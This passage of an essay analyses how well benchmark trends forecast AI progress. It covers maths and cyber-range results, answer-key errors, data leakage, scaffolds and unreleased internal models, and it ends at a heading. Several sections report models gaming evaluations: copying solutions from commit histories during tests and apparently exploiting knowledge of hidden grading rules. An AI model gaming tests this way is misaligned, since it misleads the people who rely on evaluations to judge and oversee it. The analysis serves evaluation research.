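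FrontierMath had been public for only a few weeks when o3 arrived, so nobody could have calculated a meaningful yearly rate, and the jump can't be converted into years of progress. Most of the later rise came in smaller steps. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4, a separate set of 48 research-level problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On a revised version of the set, OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that by September 12, 2026, AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

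Measuring the limits of existing models would not have revealed how quickly FrontierMath scores would rise. In the year before the rise, Epoch AI counted how many of the benchmark's original problems any model had solved in any attempt. ChatGPT Agent had solved 49% at least once in 16 attempts. Thirty-two attempts by GPT-5 added only one problem that no other run had solved, so more attempts seemed to bring little. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* states its conclusion in its title. It may well have been right about those models, but the best score had passed 90% by the following September.

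### A network that went from unsolved to always solved

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks called *cyber ranges*. It spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of their completed runs (11 and 12, respectively). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended.

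AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute, which built the range, had expected it to last much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

A change from 0% to 100% overstates how much the models improved, because Zero Energy is a single network. Repeating the attempt 11 times shows only that GPT-6 Astra can reliably break into that network. The two models were much closer on tests with many tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, a large gain for one generation of models. An equal improvement in log-odds would raise a success rate of 10% to about 30%.

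On The Last Ones, an earlier range that simulates a 32-step attack, partial results showed progress before any model succeeded. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. A forecaster who looked only at complete attacks would have seen a jump from 0% to 30%, but the average step count showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

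The general pace also seemed to be increasing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The faster trend was a good reason to expect a model to solve Zero Energy sooner than planned, but forecasters could not tell from it which model would.

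Runs kept getting faster and cheaper after the score reached 100%. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A pass/fail score would now show no difference between the two models.

### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Few forecasters had expected it. The superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament had put the chance at 2.3%. Also in 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

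Olympiad problems are meant for gifted teenagers and have known solutions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by June 2026, the best model could solve six or seven of the ten questions in First Proof, a test drawn from mathematicians' own research. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. Mathematicians had previously proved a bound of 246, and later 240.

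On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof the next day.

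The forecasts recorded beforehand put the date far too late. Researchers in the December 2024 survey that Todd cites expected AI to solve a problem of this kind around 2054. Expectations had shifted by summer 2026, at least among commentators. In July, Alberto half-jokingly suggested in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that a solution might come soon to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The remark had no date or probability, so it cannot count as a successful forecast.

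The size of this jump is hard to measure because no long-running score exists for unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom have started one in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and gave each AI a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Nobody would have been able to predict from that score that AI was about to help prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

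One reason is that a set of open problems excludes whatever AI has already solved. Burnham reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that Thomas Bloom, who selected the 68 problems, estimated that AI had settled three to five others of similar quality by August. Adding four solved problems to the set would raise the score from 3% to 8%, though AI may have needed more money or human help on those. The test also measures what a model does alone on a fixed budget, whereas Alpöge guided Claude's approach.

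### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-known stall, and industry leaders repeatedly predicted them too early. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the public would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away, and in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year.

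These promises came from people with something to sell, so they are weak evidence of how well extrapolation works. The reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles are a better test. They list every *disengagement*, an occasion when the test driver had to take over or the system handed back control. The table shows the results for Google's project, which became the company Waymo in late 2016.

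| Year | Miles per disengagement |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 | about 1,200 |
| 2016 | about 5,100 |
| 2017 | about 5,600 |
| 2018 | about 11,000 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 |
| 2020 | about 29,900 |

The distance between disengagements quadrupled in 2016. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. If the distance between disengagements had kept quadrupling every year, it would have reached 500,000 miles in early 2020. Instead, it grew by less than 10% in 2017, and by an average of about 55% a year from 2016 to 2020. At that slower pace, it would reach 500,000 miles around 2027.

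The threshold was wrong; Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, when its cars still averaged under 30,000 miles between disengagements. It could do so because most disengagements would not have led to a crash and it could choose streets that its cars handled well. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few cities. Miles between disengagements grew more slowly after 2016 than the first two data points suggested. The service still arrived earlier than this slower trend implied, but then took years to spread.

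### Which cases people remember

The cases so far were chosen because they are famous, which makes jumps seem more common than they are. AI Impacts also found trends with no jump of even ten years' progress, including telecommunications since 1840 and the energy of particle accelerators. Deaths from syphilis in the United States showed no such jump after penicillin, though many people would have expected one. People rarely cite these trends as evidence that progress is predictable.

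Following many benchmarks also makes spectacular jumps seem more common than they are. Suppose only one new record in a hundred is a spectacular jump. Someone who follows 50 benchmarks, each with six new records a year, will still probably read about roughly three such jumps a year. A forecaster with a question about one particular benchmark should still assume that each new record has a one in a hundred chance of being a spectacular jump.

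Selection can also hide jumps. AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed breaks outside that period. Its method needs an earlier rate of progress, so it works poorly when a quantity rises from nothing. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls jumps of more than ten years of progress rare, but explicitly excludes those that occur when a measure first rises from zero. New AI benchmarks often start close to zero because their creators pick questions that current models get wrong. The low historical rate of jumps is therefore least informative about the benchmarks that forecasters most often ask about.

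### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable forecasting method once AI has some minimal competence at a task. If AI cannot do the task at all, there is no useful trend to extrapolate, and the forecaster should instead reason from the difficulty of the task, the available data and the computing power that a human brain needs to do it.

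Erdil reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table does not include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions about a text. A forecaster who extrapolated from it would have predicted improvements in the listed abilities and missed most of what made AI important by 2025.

The recent jumps fit this argument well. Models scored 2% on FrontierMath before o3 and under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, and none had broken into Zero Energy before GPT-6 Astra. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when forecasters failed to predict Minerva's score. Forecasts improved once FrontierMath scores were well above zero. The extrapolation for 2026 from Epoch AI's index underestimated progress, but it was far better than any forecast based on a score of 2% could have been.

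In older cases, extrapolating from programs that were already competent had mixed results. It worked for chess, where programs were competent for decades, and for Go, where the two trend lines gave dates within about three years of AlphaGo's victories. But image recognition programs already labeled about three-quarters of photographs correctly in 2011, and the trend still underestimated AlexNet's accuracy. Self-driving cars could drive thousands of miles without help in 2016, and the trend was far too optimistic. Some competence gives a forecaster a trend to extend, but progress can outpace that trend when a new method appears, or fall behind it when rare, difficult situations remain.

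Erdil's alternative also gives much vaguer answers. It starts from evolution, which produced the human brain using less than about 10^45 operations of trial and error. Erdil estimates that people have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations looking for good AI algorithms, and assumes that the total needed lies somewhere between that amount and evolution's total, with every factor of ten equally likely. If the amount used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the 15 factors of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. Starting from 10^26 would give 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but suggests that the true chance is significantly higher than 10%.

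That calculation helps a forecaster predict the order in which abilities will arrive, but not when AI will reach a given score on ARC-AGI-3. Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be easier for AI than its reputation suggests, because evolution has given people highly efficient methods for seeing and moving but not for science. The mathematical results of 2026 support that prediction. The slow progress of self-driving cars is also consistent with it, but was already well known when Erdil wrote.

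A low score also does not show that a jump is close. Before September 2026, the score was zero both on Zero Energy and on Elite, a group of hacking challenges in Irregular's tests. GPT-6 Astra then solved Zero Energy in every completed run but, like GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none of the Elite challenges.

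## Audits of the tests: errors, leaks and changing conditions

Some of the jumps and stalls in a benchmark's scores come from the test itself. Errors in the answer key lower scores, questions that a model saw in training raise them, and changes in how people run the test can do either. A fault that grows or shrinks over time distorts a forecast more than a constant one, because it changes the slope of the curve, while a constant fault mostly shifts the whole curve up or down.

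### Errors in the answer key

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors. For some questions, the answer key was wrong. Others had two correct options or none, or left out essential information. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Error rates varied widely by subject, and 57% of the virology questions checked had errors.

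Errors like these lower strong models' scores more than weak models'. Suppose no model can match the answer key on the faulty questions. A model that knows half the material then loses about 3 points, and one that knows everything loses 6.5. Progress therefore seems to slow near the top of the test.

Errors can also change rankings. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology on all the questions and first on the sound ones alone. But only about 43 sound questions remained in the sample, so a small difference in score could move a model several places. Llama's 93% was one question better than the 91% of the models in fifth place.

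In MMLU's professional law and formal logic sections, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorized the answer key, including its mistakes. Their explanation is more convincing for logic, where many of the answers are simply wrong, than for law, where a question's only flaw may be that it doesn't specify American law. A model that had memorized mistakes could score above the test's supposed ceiling. Lee considers a score much higher than 93% impossible without cheating.

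### Software tests that are too strict or too lenient

On SWE-bench Verified, a program grades each fix by running software tests from the original project. By early 2026 the best score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks.

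Of the 138 tasks audited, 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request.

The audit covered only difficult tasks, and the 59.4% it found flawed amount to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. That estimate was much too low, because Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% six weeks later and must have passed at least 50 or so of the 82. It may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or memorized them in training.

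OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers had judged 249 broken.

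Tests that are too strict can lower scores by rejecting good fixes, and tests that are too lenient can raise them by accepting incomplete ones. A model that solved every sound task and no others would have scored about 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

SWE-bench Pro's lenient tests had already drawn criticism in February. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks posted the day after OpenAI's recommendation, found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. OpenAI's engineers chose leniency as the main problem in only 9.4% of tasks. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's initial filter drew in part on failed attempts, which reveal strict tests but not lenient ones.

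Lenient tests raise the minimum score and strict tests lower the maximum, so the same improvement in ability changes the score less.

### Test questions in the training data

Models learn from online text, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect by commissioning GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In timed trials, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. A model that did worse on the new problems had therefore probably benefited from familiarity with the old ones.

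Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. So in 2024, leaks of GSM8K problems distorted comparisons among smaller models more than the frontier trend. The leading models may still have seen the old problems. The researchers think these models could probably solve such problems anyway, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop.

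More recent evidence points to worse leakage for at least one developer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four *base models* (models that have had pretraining but no later training) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any options and the reference answer all matched the original.

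Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval in this way, including a typo in one of the solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This adjustment underestimates ability, since a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorized. The published figures are enough to calculate how ERNIE did on the questions it did not reproduce.

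| Benchmark | Share leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Score on the other questions alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE answered 86% of the other GSM8K questions correctly, so its ability is probably much closer to 86% than to 17%. But it may have trained on those questions too without reciting them, and only six HumanEval problems remained. A set of new problems like GSM1k would be a better test.

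Leaks also affected SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the tasks, and each could reproduce details of some descriptions or solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the software version that introduced a parameter missing from the description. Those 31 tasks add 6.2 points to a score, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. OpenAI did not establish how many of them GPT-5.2 solved from memory.

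The effect of leaks on a forecast depends on whether they are growing. Suppose real improvement would raise the score from 50% to 60% in a year. If leaks also give the newer model the answers to a random 20% of the questions, it will score 68%. A log-odds line through 50% and 68% reaches 90% in 1.9 more years, while a line through 50% and 60% takes 4.4 years. If the older model had the leaked answers too, the scores would be 60% and 68%, and progress would look slightly slower than it was.

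*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones, which specialists write and fewer people copy. That would limit how much leaks inflate scores, since strong models can answer the easy questions anyway. ERNIE doesn't fit this pattern well, since it reproduced 35% of a version of GPQA but only 7% of MMLU, which is much easier.

### Training for a known test and gaming the scorer

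Developers can raise a score without using the actual test questions, by training on similar tasks or on the answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested for this with MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

These drops are larger than those on GSM1k, but they are weaker evidence. In GSM1k's checks, people found the new problems no harder than GSM8K's, and two models from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets. Without similar checks, some of the 13- and 16-point drops could be due to the changed tasks being harder.

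There is more direct evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned about hidden tests. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, it mentioned grading rules that were missing from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In a task on harmonizing a melody, it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. General knowledge of music might be enough to produce conventional ranges. But an earlier audit found that the model kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors had changed the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain.

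Models can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. Such copying raises scores, and it may also steepen the trend, because more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts. Scores would then jump when models discover a shortcut and fall when testers remove it.

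### What developers choose to publish

Companies decide which results to announce. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) covers 34 models from ten companies. Most of the scores came from the developers, and independent checks came weeks or months later. The newest points on a trend are therefore the least likely to have been checked independently, even though they have a large influence on a forecast.

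Companies also report scores on tests that nobody else can run. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 68.5%. OpenAI did not disclose the tasks or any other company's results. For public tests, OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about signs of memorization but continue to report the scores.

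If companies publish only their best results, the frontier score will be higher than a typical run of the same models. If they stop reporting a test, its frontier score stays at the last published record and the curve goes flat, however much models improve. OpenAI has dropped SWE-bench Verified, so that test's curve no longer includes new results from one of the leading companies. A forecaster could easily mistake the missing results for a slowdown.

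### One model with two scaffolds

The same model can also score very differently depending on its scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The simple scaffold, built for *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, had only a file editor and two tools for running commands and code, and it stopped after 50 messages. The best public scaffolds generally use more computing power and instructions written for the benchmark, such as steps for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again.

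Changing the scaffold raised the score from 33% to 62.2%, a gain of 1.2 in log-odds. The researchers' forecast for simple scaffolds rises from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028, or about 1.0 a year in log-odds. The gain from changing the scaffold was therefore larger than a year of the progress they expected from new models.

A trend that combines the two kinds of result measures scaffolds as well as models. If the early points come from simple scaffolds and the later ones from elaborate scaffolds, the curve will overstate how fast the models improved. It will flatten once scaffolds stop improving, even if models continue to improve at the same pace. The researchers' high-elicitation forecast has this weakness. They accepted it because they wanted to predict the best score anyone would achieve, and developers do improve their scaffolds. Their low-elicitation forecast measures the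 models more cleanly but gives a lower score than the best public results.

### How quickly tests wear out

Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were highly saturated, and 14 of those were in the highest category. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend with age was not statistically significant. The researchers measured each benchmark only once, so their figures do not show how long a typical benchmark lasts before it saturates. They also chose mostly popular benchmarks, which developers may have had more reason to optimize for.

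Several common precautions made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only eight of the 60 were private. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average.

Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the researchers' index depends on the standard error, which is smaller for a larger test. More questions still help anyone ranking models, because they make small differences visible. But the finding does not mean that scores on larger tests take longer to reach the ceiling.

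Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The researchers listed ARC-AGI, for example, as unsaturated despite years of exposure, but GPT-6 Astra has since saturated its first two versions. Expert writing may delay saturation, but forecasters can't assume that an expert-written test will last.

### Gaps in the public record

Costa's audit of August 2026 began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data. Costa collected records on 62 models, 12 benchmark versions and 144 events, such as model releases, test results and corrections, and concluded that the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions.

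Records of training compute and of ability rarely covered the same models. Costa had training compute for 43 of the 62 models and METR time horizons for 26, but had both for only seven. The gaps are not random, since all 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate and none had a time horizon.

The link between versions of a test was also uncertain. For seven models with results on both versions of METR's task suite, each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Joining the two series without an adjustment would make progress appear to speed up by about a fifth when the test changed. Seven models are enough to reliably detect a change in scale of about 25%, but Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change would take 23 to 31 models, depending on the test.

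The last problem was that the evidence depended on a few sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence was equivalent to fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks are biased, most of the results have the same bias.

The 73% probably overstates the problem because it includes two figures, the 50% and 80% horizons, for each of 26 models. Counting each model once would lower METR's share to 58%. Costa also selected the records for an analysis built around METR's measure, and describes them as an audit sample, not a complete list. The shortage of models with data on both compute and time horizons is more serious, but it mainly affects forecasts based on compute. Costa accepts that a forecast based on release dates can still be useful.

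### Percentages without a natural unit

Lewis's objection that measures of AI have no equal-sized units applies to percentage scores even if every question is sound and nothing has leaked. A percentage depends on which questions the test's creators happened to include, so progress across the same models can seem to speed up on one test and slow down on another.

Suppose three models come out a year apart, and each can solve every problem up to a certain difficulty. Two tests have 100 problems each. On both tests, the oldest model solves 20 problems and the second solves 20 more. The newest model solves another 10 on the first test and another 50 on the second. The scores are therefore 20%, 40% and 50% on the first test, and 20%, 40% and 90% on the second.

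Converting the scores to log-odds does not help. A straight line through 20% and 40% in log-odds predicts 64% for the newest model on both tests, which is 14 points too high on one and 26 points too low on the other. The first two scores don't show how many problems are only slightly too hard for the second model. A sudden rise on a real test may likewise mean that a model has learned one skill that many of the questions require.

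Relative comparisons are more reliable. The three models rank in the same order on both tests. Time lags also stay the same on any scale that keeps the scores in order. If one company matches a rival's score eight months later, the lag is eight months on every such scale. Rankings can still depend on the mix of questions when models have different strengths. A model that is better at hard problems but makes more mistakes on easy ones may come first on one test and second on another.

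### What testers can repair

Faulty questions are the easiest problem to fix. Testers can remove them and recalculate the scores of old and new models from saved answers, which keeps the trend continuous. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with review results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on the cleanest questions. OpenAI published its overall estimate for SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot use its audit to correct past scores. Audits should become cheaper, and therefore more common, now that AI agents can run the code and inspect failed attempts.

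Corrections matter most when only a few questions separate the best models. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Adding harder tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

When benchmark questions leak into training data, testers need new ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used AI to generate new questions, then checked for memorization by asking models to guess the wording of a missing wrong option. Three leading models guessed correctly much less often on the new questions than on existing benchmarks. But scores on new questions form a separate trend, which forecasters can connect to the old one only if testers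 run enough models on both sets of questions.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that keeping the questions private removes only one cause of inflated scores. Agents may still find answers while they work, so testers also need to remove commit histories and restrict internet access. Even without leaks, a score is hard to interpret if the tester does not report the scaffold and the computing budget.

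For new models, testers can easily handle differences between scaffolds by running every model with the same scaffold and budget, and plotting the best public results separately. Repairing the older part of the trend is harder because companies withdraw old models, so testers can't rerun them. Selective reporting is the hardest to correct because outside testers can check a published score but can't recover results that a company never released.

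## Unpublished models inside the laboratories

Companies' unpublished results include those of their newest models. A developer usually has a model for weeks or months before releasing it to the public. Because of this *release lag*, the frontier score describes what laboratories could do some time ago. Anyone who extends a public trend needs to know how long the lag is and whether it is changing.

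### How the lag distorts a trend

Suppose ability doubles every 3.6 months, roughly the pace measured on METR's original task suite for models since 2024. If the lag is always 4 months, the best *internal model* (one a developer has trained and may be using but has not released) is 4/3.6 = 1.1 doublings ahead of the best public one, which makes it about 2^1.1 = 2.2 times as capable. If the best public model had a time horizon of 10 hours, the best internal model would have one of about 22 hours.

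A constant four-month lag delays every date on the public trend but doesn't change its slope. A forecaster can ignore the lag when estimating when the public will get an ability, and subtract four months from that date to estimate when a laboratory will have it.

When the lag between building a model and releasing it changes, the public trend misstates the rate of progress. If the lag grows from 2 months to 6 over a year, the public sees only 8 months of progress in those 12. The measured slope is then a third too low, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months looks like 5.4. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one month (167 working hours) takes 3.4 doublings, which is about 12 months at the true pace and 18 at the apparent one.

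In general, if progress is a straight line on the chosen scale and the lag at time t is L(t), then

public slope = internal slope × (1 − dL/dt)

In the example, dL/dt is 4/12, or one third. If the lag instead shrinks from 6 months to 2, the public sees 16 months of progress in 12, and the slope is a third too high. A forecaster could mistake this for faster research when companies are only releasing models sooner. Once the lag stops changing, the public slope returns to the true one, and the forecaster sees a second bend that is also not caused by a change in the pace of research.

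### How long models stay unreleased

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card, and the company released it about seven months later, in March 2023. For the last five of those months, the best public score on MMLU was 75.2%, while OpenAI had a model that later scored 86.4%.

The lag was shorter for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the model's scores six weeks after it first used an early version internally. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to the model and its release as separate events. During those six weeks, the best public score on SWE-bench Verified stayed near 81%. Anthropic later reported 93.9% for the model, though the early version may not yet have been capable of that score.

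Anthropic could also follow progress on tests that outsiders never see. In one, each new model tries to speed up code that trains AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview, still unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup therefore doubled a little over four times in eleven months, but this is a single test, and its scale has no obvious relation to METR's.

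Laboratories keep some models internal for longer and never release others. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to Retraction Watch, on October 6 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Anthropic published a chart of its progress on December 4, and the last three points were internal models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

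Forecasters cannot derive a single correction from these cases. GPT-4's seven-month lag is measured from the end of training and Mythos Preview's six-week lag from first internal use, which explains part of the difference. An average lag over released models is also too short because it excludes shelved ones. OpenAI said in November that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. If the requirements keep tightening, its lag will grow, and its public scores will understate the pace of its research.

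### Which models count in a forecast

The answer to "When will an AI score 90% on SWE-bench Verified?" depends on which models count. If internal models count, the date is no later than April 7, 2026, and possibly as early as February, but only Anthropic could say exactly when. If the score must be published, the date is April 7. If the public must be able to use the model, Mythos Preview does not qualify, because Anthropic did not make it generally available. Two forecasters who agree about the pace of progress could therefore give dates months apart if they count different models.

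Each version suits a different purpose. A government worried about what a company could do with its own model needs the internal date, while an employer planning to buy AI tools needs the date of general availability. For a contest, the published score is usually most practical because the judges can check it. A question about internal models may have no answer until a company chooses to reveal the answer, perhaps years later.

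A workable forecasting question might be "What is the highest score that a developer or independent tester will publish by December 31 for any model, released or not?" Its wording should also make clear whether a score counts from the day of the test or the day of publication. Otherwise, the score of a model tested in November and announced in February could count toward either year.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

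METR, an outside group, got an unusually close look at Anthropic's internal models in 2026, when it assessed how fast the company was improving them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

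METR worked from records and, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore could not check their scores by running the tests itself, but it did learn when each model had become available to most employees. With those dates, a model that Anthropic never released can go on the same timeline as the public ones.

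Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

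The benchmark evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

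That range greatly affects forecast dates. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Gaining another 30 points would take 21 months at 1.1 times the earlier pace, a year at 1.9 times and 8 months at 2.9 times.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including the latest internal models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models had more effect on the shape of the trend. The public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, but the newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible. dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data quite well. Unlike a single jump, which brings every later date forward by the same amount, a steeper slope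 brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from every developer. It offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Readers cannot fully judge the headline estimate, because it rests partly on evidence beyond AECI that they cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted material. The redacted evidence may well make a stronger case than the published benchmarks do, but METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

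### Why Anthropic's progress sped up

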